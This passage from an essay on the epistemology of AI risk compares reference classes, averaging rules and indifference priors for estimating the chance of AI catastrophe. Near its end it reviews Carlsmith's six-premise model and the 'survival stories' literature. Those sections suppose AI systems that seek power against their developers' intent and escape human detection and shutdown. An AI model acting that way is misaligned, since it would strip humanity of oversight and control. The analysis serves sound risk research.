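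The gap between the arithmetic and geometric means widens as the estimates spread out. For the three megafauna figures of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, the arithmetic mean is 18.8% and the geometric mean is 4.0%. High estimates dominate an arithmetic mean because adding a tiny number to a large one barely changes it. A geometric mean depends on ratios, so an estimate a thousand times too low can reduce it greatly, and a single estimate of zero makes it zero. Freitas-Groff therefore replaced each zero with the next lowest estimate before taking geometric means. For AI systems so far, this gave a geometric mean of 0.14%, about double the arithmetic mean, which was calculated with the zeros left in.

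Good evidence supports using the geometric mean to combine people's forecasts. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several rules on predictions that 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds was more accurate than both the arithmetic mean and the median.

The geometric mean of odds also fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose the two experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten, which raises their probabilities to 9.2% and 52.6%. Taking the geometric mean of their new odds gives a probability of 25.1%, and so does averaging first and updating afterwards. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, updating first gives 30.9% and averaging first gives 36.8%, so a group's conclusion depends on when it pools its opinions.

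Another advantage of the geometric mean is its sensitivity to confident low estimates. If an outsider gives an event 10% and a specialist gives it 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. If the specialist's figure drops to 0.01%, the arithmetic mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean drops from 1.04% to 0.33%.

The argument for the arithmetic mean is that it gives the right answer when exactly one of the estimates is correct and we don't know which. In that case

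P(event) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each w is our credence that the corresponding estimate is the correct one. This follows from the laws of probability and needs no evidence about forecasters. Imagine that one surveyor gives a house a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another gives it one chance in ten trillion. The geometric mean is about one in three million, which sounds safe enough. But anyone who thinks the first surveyor is as likely as the second to be right faces a 25% chance of collapse, and should sleep elsewhere.

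Reference classes seem more like the surveyors than a crowd of forecasters. Each forecaster in Satopää's data had weighed various pieces of evidence about the same question, and pooling their forecasts combined that evidence. The megafauna rate and the rate for known extinction threats instead rest on rival ideas of what AI resembles. Suppose someone gives 10% credence to the idea that AI will be to us as humans were to the megafauna, and accepts a 50% chance of extinction if so. Their overall credence in extinction must then be at least 5%, however low the rates from the other classes are. To reach 0.032%, they would have to give that idea a credence below 0.064%, which few people could justify.

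This argument favours the arithmetic mean, but it doesn't establish 3.75%. It assumes that one of the listed classes is the right one, whereas Hájek's argument suggests that there may be no right class. It also doesn't determine the weights. The arithmetic mean would be 6.7% with all the weight on intelligent species and 0.0054% with all of it on known extinction threats. This 1,200-fold difference is much larger than the difference between the two averaging rules.

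The study's headline range, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, also contains all the estimates that would need narrowing down. The middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave estimates of 0.25% to 12%. Although the dates differ, these fall within the study's range, so it gives those experts no reason to change their estimates.

### From past catastrophes to extinction

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt instead counted catastrophes that have happened to humans. In lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour, he found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Events that killed at least 10% occurred at a rate of about 0.2% a year, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years.

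Frequency therefore fell roughly in proportion to severity. If r is the share of the population killed, the yearly rate of events at least that severe is about

0.0002 / r.

Steinhardt used this for catastrophes with many survivors. Setting r to 1 would extend it beyond that use to human extinction, giving a rate of 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years.

That step assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the events that established it. If it did, half of the catastrophes that killed at least 50% of humanity would kill everyone. The known causes of mass death give little support to this assumption. Every event that killed at least 1% of the population was an epidemic, a war or a famine. An epidemic slows as potential hosts become scarce, and a famine eases when there are fewer people to feed. The pattern fails even for smaller events. Those that killed at least 0.1% of the population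 occurred at a rate of 8% a year, while the formula predicts 20%, although incomplete records may explain some of the shortfall.

The long survival of humans and related species is also hard to reconcile with such a high rate. Freitas-Groff lists estimates of natural extinction risk that the philosopher Toby Ord derived from how long various species have lasted. The extrapolated rate is forty times the highest of these, which is five in a million per year. Steinhardt's data include events caused by war, which Ord's estimates leave out, but war would have to be far more dangerous than nature to explain the gap.

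Even a sound extrapolation would estimate only the risk from all causes together. AI's share can't be extrapolated, because AI caused none of the recorded events. Steinhardt therefore looked at what the worst catastrophes had in common. Many involved something that could spread or copy itself, or groups that could coordinate, and AI systems may be able to do both. Steinhardt expected AI to add ten percentage points to the 5% base rate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, so two-thirds of the resulting 15% is a judgement about AI.

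A simple model can produce very different estimates, even for a better-understood danger. Beard and colleagues describe a dispute about experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. Both sides multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes and starts a pandemic. Their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude because they used different numbers for these chances.

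### Why asteroids are different

We can extrapolate from small events to large ones when we know how they are related, as we do for asteroid impacts. The record of small impacts shows how often larger ones should occur, but scientists also need to know how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that data from nuclear weapons tests, along with some assumptions from physics, let scientists estimate how much energy would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

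Small impacts are a good reference class for large ones because the same physical process produces both. AI incidents don't fall on a comparable scale. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is not a smaller version of a system that seizes power, so we would learn little about how often systems seize power by counting more deaths of this kind. This is a more serious problem for the study's incident data than the small number of deaths.

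A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. We can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody acts to reduce it, then estimate how much a deflection programme would help. But AI risk exists only because of human activity, and companies work on making AI controllable as part of making it useful, so it is hard to say what doing nothing about the risk would mean. Two forecasters may give different probabilities only because they imagine different amounts of safety work.

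### Is any class close enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that no proposed reference class is similar enough to AI catastrophe to support a probability estimate. They place predictions on a spectrum that starts with coin tosses, where past tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, different data sets might give estimates that differ by 20%, which an insurer can accept. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. Tetlock has noted that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent in 2015, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI far more unusual than that. They think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of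 it.

The top of Freitas-Groff's range is almost 1,700 times the bottom, whereas an insurer's estimates might vary by 20%. Freitas-Groff concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large".

But "anything" is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, and that no prediction has one clearly correct class. If similarity comes in degrees, so does relevance. The fate of the megafauna is at least slight evidence that a more capable newcomer can destroy others without meaning to, and humanity has survived dozens of frightening inventions, which is slight evidence that it can survive another. Nobody knows how slight this evidence is, so a prior calculated from it is uncertain too.

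Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference class tennis by arguing that a range of answers is still informative. Some classes are more plausible than others, and we can see which ones someone must rely on to reach a given number. Someone who gives extinction a probability above 50%, for example, will find little support in the study outside the figures for humans and the megafauna. They can still hold that view, but they have to defend that comparison. Even the study's low average, 0.032%, is about 1 in 3,100, which is a reason not to dismiss the risk as vanishingly small.

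This reply succeeds against Andreessen's 0% and casts doubt on Yampolskiy's 99.9%, but it is less useful for judging the estimates in between. The ends of the range reflect Freitas-Groff's choice of classes and way of combining them, not limits imposed by data, and the study contains no derivation of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 6. Adding more classes like the megafauna, or more like the asteroids, could shift the range without any new discovery about AI.

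A further reply is that we have to make decisions whether or not we have a number. Beard and colleagues argue that setting priorities among dangers, or accepting one risk to reduce another, requires some way to quantify them. In the blog post *how do we make uncertainty usable*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts notes that people in other fields already use subjective probabilities for events that can't repeat. No one can measure how often a particular company goes bankrupt in a given month, because it can't happen often enough, yet people have to take the risk into account and put a number on it.

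Bankruptcy is an easier case than extinction, because many other companies have failed and a lender who misjudges the odds soon loses money. But it shows that an event's uniqueness is not in itself a reason to refuse to give it a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as an academic activity but object to governments using them. In their view, a state that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a probability estimate without a method behind it can't provide one. They put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

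One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the risk, as the essay maintains. The reader added that if a policy should do some good when the risk is negligible, it should presumably also be good enough when the risk is high. This is a fair criticism. Some policies, such as better defences against cyberattacks, may meet both conditions. But a burdensome restriction might be worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 1%. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean would then support the restriction, and the geometric mean would count against it. A government that rejects both numbers and declines to restrict AI is still acting as though the risk were below the threshold.

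Narayanan and Kapoor also use historical comparisons of their own. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk asked Narayanan what it means to call AI a "normal" technology. Narayanan compared AI to electricity and the industrial revolutions, and concluded that even a powerful technology takes decades to transform society. That is an outside view with general-purpose technologies as its reference class. It is consistent with their essay, which allows that past breakthroughs can offer qualitative insight. But their argument relies heavily on the expectation of slow change, which depends on a reference class that someone who compares AI to a new species would reject.

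Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI catastrophe has not changed much as AI has improved. In September 2026, they still listed the critique among their foundational essays in *At a glance*, a guide to their newsletter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that criminals and hostile states will misuse AI, but argue for making society more resilient to attacks instead of restricting which models companies can release. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They want to test that possibility directly by giving AI agents long, open-ended research tasks and measuring how well the agents do. The results could eventually change people's estimates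 of how fast AI will advance, but people would still need a prior about what happens when it does.

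## The principle of indifference and its dependence on how possibilities are divided

Someone who finds no reference class convincing can look for a prior in symmetry instead, usually by applying the principle of indifference. If exactly one of n alternatives must come true and there is no reason to favour one over another, each gets a probability of 1/n. An event's probability is then the share of the alternatives in which it occurs.

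The principle works well for games of chance. A die has six faces, so a roll has a 1/6 chance of showing a four. A pack of 52 cards contains four aces, so the chance of drawing one is 1/13. In *Why Not Bayes*, the philosopher of science John Norton explains this success by invariance. We could swap the labels "heads" and "tails" on a coin without changing anything that bears on how it lands, because the mechanics of a toss favour neither side, so the two outcomes must have the same probability.

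Norton also considers an untossed coin lying in a drawer. No physical process has made its two sides equally likely to face up, but someone who knows nothing about how it lies still has no reason to favour heads. Applying the principle to AI catastrophe would likewise rely on ignorance instead of physics.

Even with coins, the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on which alternatives we count. The eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean d'Alembert asked how likely we are to get heads at least once in two tosses. He reasoned that heads on the first toss makes the second unnecessary, which leaves three alternatives: heads on the first toss, tails then heads, and tails twice. Two of the three are favourable, so he answered 2/3. The right answer is 3/4, because heads on the first toss covers two of the four equally likely sequences. We can check this by tossing coins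 many times, but we cannot check a prior for AI catastrophe in the same way.

### Books, cubes and chords

The economist John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name, described one of its simplest failures in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. It is either red or not red, so indifference gives red a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue each get 1/2. These probabilities add up to 3/2, but the total can't exceed 1 because the colours exclude one another.

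Listing all the colours might fix this example, but that approach doesn't work for quantities that vary continuously. Bas van Fraassen showed this in 1989 with a factory that makes cubes with edges of any length up to 2 cm. How likely is it that the next cube's edge is no longer than 1 cm?

- Edge lengths run from 0 to 2 cm, and half of that range is at most 1 cm, so the answer is 1/2.
- The area of a face runs from 0 to 4 cm². An edge of 1 cm gives a face of 1 cm², so the answer is 1/4.
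- The volume runs from 0 to 8 cm³. An edge of 1 cm gives a volume of 1 cm³, so the answer is 1/8.

All three calculations describe the same cubes. Someone who is indifferent between equal ranges of length can't also be indifferent between equal ranges of volume.

The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had published a geometrical version in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle of radius r, with its corners on the circle. He then asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

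One method is to choose the chord's two ends at random. We can turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3.

Another method is to pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius. Each side of the triangle lies r/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point falls on the inner half of the radius, which has a probability of 1/2.

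We could also pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies within r/2 of the centre. That inner circle has an area of π(r/2)², a quarter of the full πr², so the probability is 1/4.

The axioms of probability can't settle the matter, because all three answers satisfy them. Swanson (2024) observes in *The Principles of Probability* that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous formulation of the principle and uses it only as a rule of thumb.

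### What the principle gives for AI catastrophe

Either AI catastrophe will happen this century or it won't. Indifference between the two gives a probability of 1/2.

Someone else might list four outcomes: AI progress stalls, governments halt it, very powerful AI stays under human control, or AI catastrophe occurs. The principle of indifference then gives catastrophe a probability of 1/4. A third person might keep the first three outcomes but split catastrophe into human extinction and permanent loss of control without extinction. Two of the five outcomes are then catastrophic, so the probability of catastrophe is 2/5. These people may agree on every fact about AI.

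Another approach is to be indifferent about the size of the risk. Suppose there is some unknown risk c of AI catastrophe over the coming century, and we give it a uniform prior, which treats equal ranges between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Our probability of catastrophe is then the average value of c:

∫₀¹ c dc = 1/2.

Now suppose that the unknown quantity is a yearly risk r, which stays constant for 100 years. Humanity gets through the century with probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. With a uniform prior on r, the probability of catastrophe is

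1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ dr = 1 − 1/101 ≈ 99%.

A person who thinks in orders of magnitude might prefer a log-uniform prior. On such a prior, the century's risk is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 10% and 100%. If the risk can be anything from one in a million to 1, its density is 1/(c ln 10⁶), and the probability of catastrophe is

∫ c × 1/(c ln 10⁶) dc = (1 − 10⁻⁶) / ln 10⁶ ≈ 1/13.8 ≈ 7.2%.

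The lower limit also matters. Starting from one in a thousand gives 14.5%, and starting from one in a billion gives 4.8%.

These are only a few of the possible choices:

| Quantity with a uniform prior | Probability of catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of the century's risk, from one in a million to 1 | 7.2% |
| The century's risk | 50% |
| Constant risk per decade | 90.9% |
| Logarithm of the century's chance of survival, from one in a million to 1 | 92.8% |
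| Constant risk per year | 99.0% |
| Constant risk per month | 99.9% |

If we divide the century into n equal periods with the same unknown risk, and assign a uniform prior to that risk, the probability of catastrophe during the century is n/(n + 1), so using shorter periods brings it closer to 1. A log-uniform prior can support optimism or pessimism, depending on whether we apply it to the risk or to the chance of survival.

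The 99% figure looks absurd because a uniform prior on the yearly risk implies a 50% chance of catastrophe in the first year alone. A uniform prior on the century's risk, spread evenly over the years, implies about 1% for the first year. Most people would find 1% more sensible, but they would be relying on what they know about AI and the world, since ignorance gives no reason to prefer either prior.

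### Looking for the right alternatives

Keynes proposed that we apply the principle only to alternatives we can't divide into further alternatives of the same kind. This rules out "red or not red", because "not red" covers blue, black and other colours. It also rules out d'Alembert's division of two coin tosses, because "heads at once" covers both heads-heads and heads-tails.

Keynes's rule fails for the cube factory because any range of lengths can be divided into shorter ranges. Norton makes this point against relying only on the finest division of the possibilities. Even where a finest division exists, we may not know what it is. AI catastrophe has the same problem. We could split extinction by its cause, its year or the company whose system is responsible, and then split each of those again. The rule therefore excludes both 1/2 and 1/4 but gives no other value. Keynes could have accepted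 this result, because he thought that many probabilities have no numerical value. Others kept looking for basic alternatives. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for example, counted complete descriptions of simple worlds.

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist Edwin Jaynes pointed out that Bertrand does not specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer should not depend on them. Suppose someone throws long straws onto a floor with a circle drawn on it, and someone else draws a smaller circle inside the first, a little off-centre. Many straws form chords of both circles, and the same rule for random chords should describe both sets. Jaynes showed that only Bertrand's second method, which gives 1/2, passes this test. He and a colleague then threw broom straws at a circle on the floor, and the results of 128 tosses agreed well with the prediction.

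Jaynes's result about straws is impressive, but a person who picks the chord's ends by spinning a pointer twice will find that a third of the chords are longer than the triangle's side. Jaynes's symmetry gives the answer for one broad kind of physical process, and we have to know that the chords come from such a process before applying it.

For the cube factory, the corresponding symmetry concerns units. If we have no idea of the factory's scale, our prior should be the same whether we measure in centimetres or inches, and only a log-uniform prior meets this condition. It also makes the three answers agree, because a quantity that is log-uniform in length is log-uniform in area and volume too. But such a prior can't extend down to zero, because its total would be infinite, so the answer depends on the smallest edge we allow. The probability of an edge no longer than 1 cm is ln 10 / ln 20,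 or 77%, if the smallest possible edge is 1 mm, and 91% if it is a hundredth of a millimetre.

The same happens with AI catastrophe. A rate of catastrophe per year has a unit, so we can ask for a prior that stays the same if we measure per month instead. This leads to a log-uniform prior on the rate, λ. The chance of getting through 100 years is e^(−100λ), so if the rate lies between a and b, the probability of catastrophe is

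1 − (1 / ln(b/a)) × ∫ₐᵇ (e^(−100λ) / λ) dλ.

With limits of one in a million per year and one per year, this comes to about 38%. Lowering the bottom limit to one in a billion brings it down to 25%. The symmetry doesn't determine the limits, so we would need to get them from another source.

The century's risk, c, is a probability, so it has no unit to change. The most natural symmetry here is to swap catastrophe and survival. A prior that stays the same under this swap must give c and 1 − c the same average, and since the two averages add up to 1, both must be 1/2. Every such prior gives catastrophe a probability of 50%, including the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior that Freitas-Groff used before counting any inventions. A lower starting figure requires a prior that treats catastrophe and survival differently.

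Jaynes also developed the method of maximum entropy, which tells us how to spread our credence when we have some information but not enough to determine every probability. We choose the probabilities that make the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

as large as possible while fitting what we know. Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are as even as our information allows. If we learn only that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5, the method gives a six about 35% and a one about 5%.

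When we have no information, maximum entropy gives every listed alternative the same probability, so its result also depends on how we list the alternatives. Having some information doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose we knew that AI progress has a 40% chance of stalling. The method then divides the other 60% equally among the three remaining outcomes, which puts catastrophe at 20%. If we split catastrophe into extinction and loss of control, there are four remaining outcomes with 15% each, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 30%.

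In 2009 the philosopher Michael Huemer proposed applying the principle only to the most basic variables, those that explain the others. Suppose the cube factory's machines cut edges to a set length, and the area and volume follow from it. We should then be indifferent about length, and the answer is 1/2. If workers instead pour a measured quantity of metal into a mould, volume is the more basic variable and the answer is 1/8. This is a sensible way to choose, but it requires some knowledge of how the factory works.

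Applied mechanically to AI, the restriction makes catastrophe within a century almost certain. The risk over a century results from the risks in its individual years, so the yearly risk seems more basic, and a uniform prior on it gives a 99% probability of catastrophe. But the risk over a year results from the risks in its months, and so on, and the probability approaches 100% as the periods shrink. Huemer could fairly reply that stretches of time don't explain anything. Better candidates might be how hard it is to give AI systems the goals their developers intend, or how fiercely companies compete. But someone who chooses these variables, and decides how they combine to produce a catastrophe, already has a theory of AI. They must also choose a scale, because a uniform prior on the number of years needed to solve a technical problem is different from a uniform prior on the logarithm of that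 number.

### Guarding against the worst error

Richard Pettigrew defended the principle in 2016 without relying on symmetry at all. The defence starts from the idea that credences should be accurate, meaning close to 1 for truths and close to 0 for falsehoods. One common measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared distance between each credence and the truth. If someone gives n alternatives the credences p₁ to pₙ and alternative i turns out to be true, the score is

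1 − 2pᵢ + (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²).

This person's score is worst if the alternative with the lowest credence comes true. The lowest credence can't be more than 1/n, and the sum of the squared credences can't be less than 1/n, so the worst score is at least 1 − 1/n. Only equal credences keep it that low. A person who wants to minimize the worst possible error must therefore follow the principle of indifference.

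For example, someone who gives AI catastrophe a 1% probability will have an almost perfect score of 0.0002 if it doesn't happen, and a terrible score of 1.96 if it does. Someone who gives it 50% will score 0.5 either way.

This argument is valid, but its premise is very cautious. It rules out even a small increase in a person's worst possible error, however much accuracy they would gain everywhere else. William James argued that avoiding error and finding truth are separate aims, which people can reasonably weigh differently. Another well-known problem is that someone who starts with equal credence in every possible sequence of events will never learn to expect the future to resemble the past.

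Pettigrew has since weakened the conclusion. *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses an objection of this kind, inspired by Wayne Myrvold, and holds that rationality permits the uniform prior but does not require it. On this view, two people with different attitudes to the risk of error can rationally start from different priors.

Even the earlier and stronger argument doesn't determine which alternatives to use. To minimise their worst possible error over the possibilities they consider, a person who has credences only about whether AI catastrophe happens should assign it 1/2, while someone who has credences about the four outcomes should assign 1/4 to each.

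### Ignorance without a probability

Norton thinks these failures come from assuming that support always behaves like a probability, and not, as others have thought, from the principle itself. He regards the principle as a "truism of evidence", since we shouldn't support one outcome more than another without a reason.

He uses another example from Keynes. We know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. No evidence favours any of the three, so each has the same support. But we could also describe the options as France and the British Isles, which at the time included all of Ireland and Great Britain, and again no evidence favours either. The British Isles therefore have the same support as France, and so do Ireland and Great Britain individually. Probabilities can't work like this, because the probability of the British Isles is the sum of the probabilities of Ireland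 and Great Britain, so it must be larger than either unless one of them is zero.

Norton reaches the same conclusion by considering a claim and its negation. If we know nothing about a claim, we have no more reason to believe it than to deny it. Together, the two arguments imply that complete ignorance equally supports every claim that is neither logically true nor logically false, however broad or narrow the claim is. Norton represents this support with a single value, I, which is not a number between 0 and 1 and doesn't add up as probabilities do.

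Norton uses an example from Richard von Mises to argue that two descriptions of the same possibilities can be equally good. A goblet holds a mixture of wine and water, and all we know is that the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/2 and 2. A uniform prior on that ratio gives a 1/3 chance that there is more water than wine. The ratio of water to wine also lies between 1/2 and 2, and a uniform prior on it gives a 2/3 chance of the same thing. The two descriptions are symmetric, so neither is finer or more basic. This is a serious problem for Keynes and Huemer, whose repairs to the principle depend on finding a privileged description.

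Norton also warns against drawing strong conclusions from ignorance. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that there is only one possible world with nothing in it but infinitely many with something, so the probability that nothing exists is zero. Norton calls this a fallacy, because it derives near certainty from premises with almost no content. The 99% chance of AI catastrophe has the same defect, because we assumed nothing about AI except that its yearly risk is constant and unknown.

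A drawback of Norton's view is that an ignorant person has no prior to put into Bayes' rule, so even very strong evidence could not give them a posterior. Norton accepts that the rules of probability apply only where background facts justify them, as they do in a casino. When Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates of AI risk unreliable, they come close to disputing that our knowledge of AI provides such facts.

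The value I is also wrong for people who know something, and nearly everyone who gives an opinion on AI catastrophe knows a good deal. They know that humans have survived so far, that companies are spending heavily on more capable systems, and that methods for controlling those systems are imperfect. Norton's argument shows that they can't turn their remaining ignorance into a number by dividing 1 by the number of possibilities, but it doesn't settle what number, if any, their knowledge supports.

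### Alexander and Cowen

Two bloggers argued in 2023 over what total uncertainty about AI implies. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical new technology, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered extinction caused by AI a distant possibility, like every other future we might imagine, and thought society should go ahead with the technology.

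Scott Alexander replied to Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that we can't conclude things will be fine just because we have no idea how they will go. Cowen had other reasons for going ahead with AI, including its benefits and his belief that the world faces upheaval with or without it. But Alexander was right that agnosticism alone doesn't make extinction unlikely.

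Alexander suggested that Cowen could be read as arguing that there are perhaps 100 possible futures and extinction is only one of them, so its probability is 1%. Alexander asked readers to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, they might all be dead, or they might want to kill everyone. We can make it look as unlikely as we please that they want to kill everyone by adding harmless possibilities to the list. The calculation assumes that all the scenarios are equally specific and equally likely, which nobody has shown.

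Catastrophe also covers many different scenarios. If there are 100 equally likely futures and AI destroys humanity in 30 of them, each future has a probability of only 1%, but extinction has a probability of 30%. Cowen also distrusted such lists, on the grounds that destruction is much easier to describe than the complicated ways in which a society holds together, so people who spend a long time imagining futures will tend to become more pessimistic. He may well be right about the lists people make, but this is a reason not to count scenarios at all, so it doesn't support a low probability.

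Alexander then proposed that if we have no idea whether a statement such as "bloxors are greeblic" is true, we should give it a probability of 50%. He argued that anyone who gives a different figure must be relying on something more than uncertainty and should say what it is.

There is a good case for giving 50% to a statement whose words we don't understand. We can't tell whether a word like "greeblic" is a positive description or the denial of one, and 50% is the only probability we can give to both a statement and its negation. If a long list contains many such statements and the negation of each, exactly half of the list is true. A person who can't tell the statements apart will therefore be calibrated if they give each one 50%, and any other single figure would be too high or too low on average.

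Keynes's objection about the book applies here too. Suppose bloxors could be greeblic, mizzly or trundic, but only one of the three. We can't give each option 50%. Alexander could answer that someone who knows this is no longer totally uncertain, because they have learned that "greeblic" is one option among several. This answer defends the 50% for bloxors but not for AI, because we understand the words "AI will cause human extinction" and know that extinction is one of many things that could happen. The statement and its negation are no more alike than "the aliens kill all humans" and "the aliens do anything else", so Alexander's objection to counting 100 scenarios also applies to counting two.

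Alexander didn't use 50% for AI either. He gave a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, without a deadline, and said he had thought about the question a lot. His 50% rule is more useful as a challenge to people who call extinction a distant possibility, because that is a claim about AI and needs the same sort of argument as the claim that extinction is likely.

### Estimates built from stages

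Few researchers openly apply the principle of indifference to AI catastrophe, but it can still affect their estimates when they divide the question into stages and choose a moderate probability for each stage they are unsure about.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The event is an existential catastrophe, which would destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, caused by AI systems that seek power in ways their developers didn't intend. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

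| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand power and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
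| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. Carlsmith warned that this result might depend too much on the number of premises. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise lowers the product. As a check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises and assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%.

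The agreement is only weak evidence against the bias, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two sets of numbers consistent and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone with no settled views might give every premise 50%, and would then get a probability of catastrophe of 1.6% from six premises, 12.5% from three, and 50% from a single direct question.

Carlsmith gave reasons for the probability of each premise rather than treating the premises as equally uncertain. Still, using low and high values for these probabilities gave results from roughly 1% to 40%. The 5% estimate is also a lower bound, since such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

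Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity could survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
- We can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

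Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that probability by multiplying the chance that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They set no deadline for the destruction. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It falls to 0.01% if each story has a 90% chance of success, and rises to 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues don't claim that 50% follows from ignorance, and they argue separately that each story faces serious difficulties. They conclude that the probability of destruction is significant, say at least 5%.

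Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, thinks that starting from destruction and looking for ways to be saved helps us partition the possibilities better. It may well help us notice what could save us, but it also has a large effect on the estimate of anyone who uses 50% as a default. If they instead listed four ways for AI to destroy humanity, and gave each a 50% chance if the earlier ones didn't happen, humanity would survive only by escaping all four, and the probability of destruction would be 93.75%.

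*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows how much the 6.25% can change even if we keep the same survival stories. Some methods of detecting and disabling dangerous AI would rely on AI systems with safe goals, so they can't work if the third story has failed. Grossi divides the 50% for the fourth story equally between methods of this kind and all others, which leaves a 25% chance that the story succeeds. The probability of destruction then rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. Dividing the methods into three kinds, two of which depend on earlier stories, raises it to 10.4%.

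One could fairly object that the original 50% already assumed that the third story had failed, so Grossi's corrected figure of 9.4% counts that failure twice. But the objection also shows that an ignorant person could apply the 50% before or after taking the failure into account, and the principle of indifference doesn't determine which.

Grossi then considers a fifth story, covering every way of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving this story a 50% chance halves the probability of destruction to 3.1%. If it contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability of destruction would fall to 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. The highest of Grossi's figures is 27 times the lowest, though all of them came from someone who claims to be indifferent.

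Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that missing stories are a general weakness of the method and make the risk look too high. One missing story is a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, none of which shares our goals. Humanity might survive because the other systems would resist any that tried to take over, even though nobody had banned or limited AI, given it safe goals or kept it under reliable human supervision. We could add a catch-all story, but Dung points out that we can't estimate the probability of scenarios we have never considered.

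Cappelen and colleagues don't regard their four stories as the uniquely correct way to divide the future. They accept that their method in principle gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the problem to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. We might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons the friend would miss it. Other things could keep the friend away, but it would be odd if one of them did.

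We know why people miss parties because we have seen many people miss them. But nobody has seen a species survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI, so we have no similar reason to think that our list covers the main possibilities.

Dung recommends combining the two methods. Arguments like Carlsmith's overlook some routes to catastrophe and so give a lower bound, while survival stories give an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This check is useful if both estimates concern the same event and period. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% is higher than 6.25%, but it covers permanent loss of power as well as extinction, and only until 2070. Both bounds also depend on the probabilities chosen for the stages. Omitting a survival story makes the estimate too high only if the other stories' probabilities are right, and someone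 who chose 50% for each for lack of a better idea has no reason to think they are.

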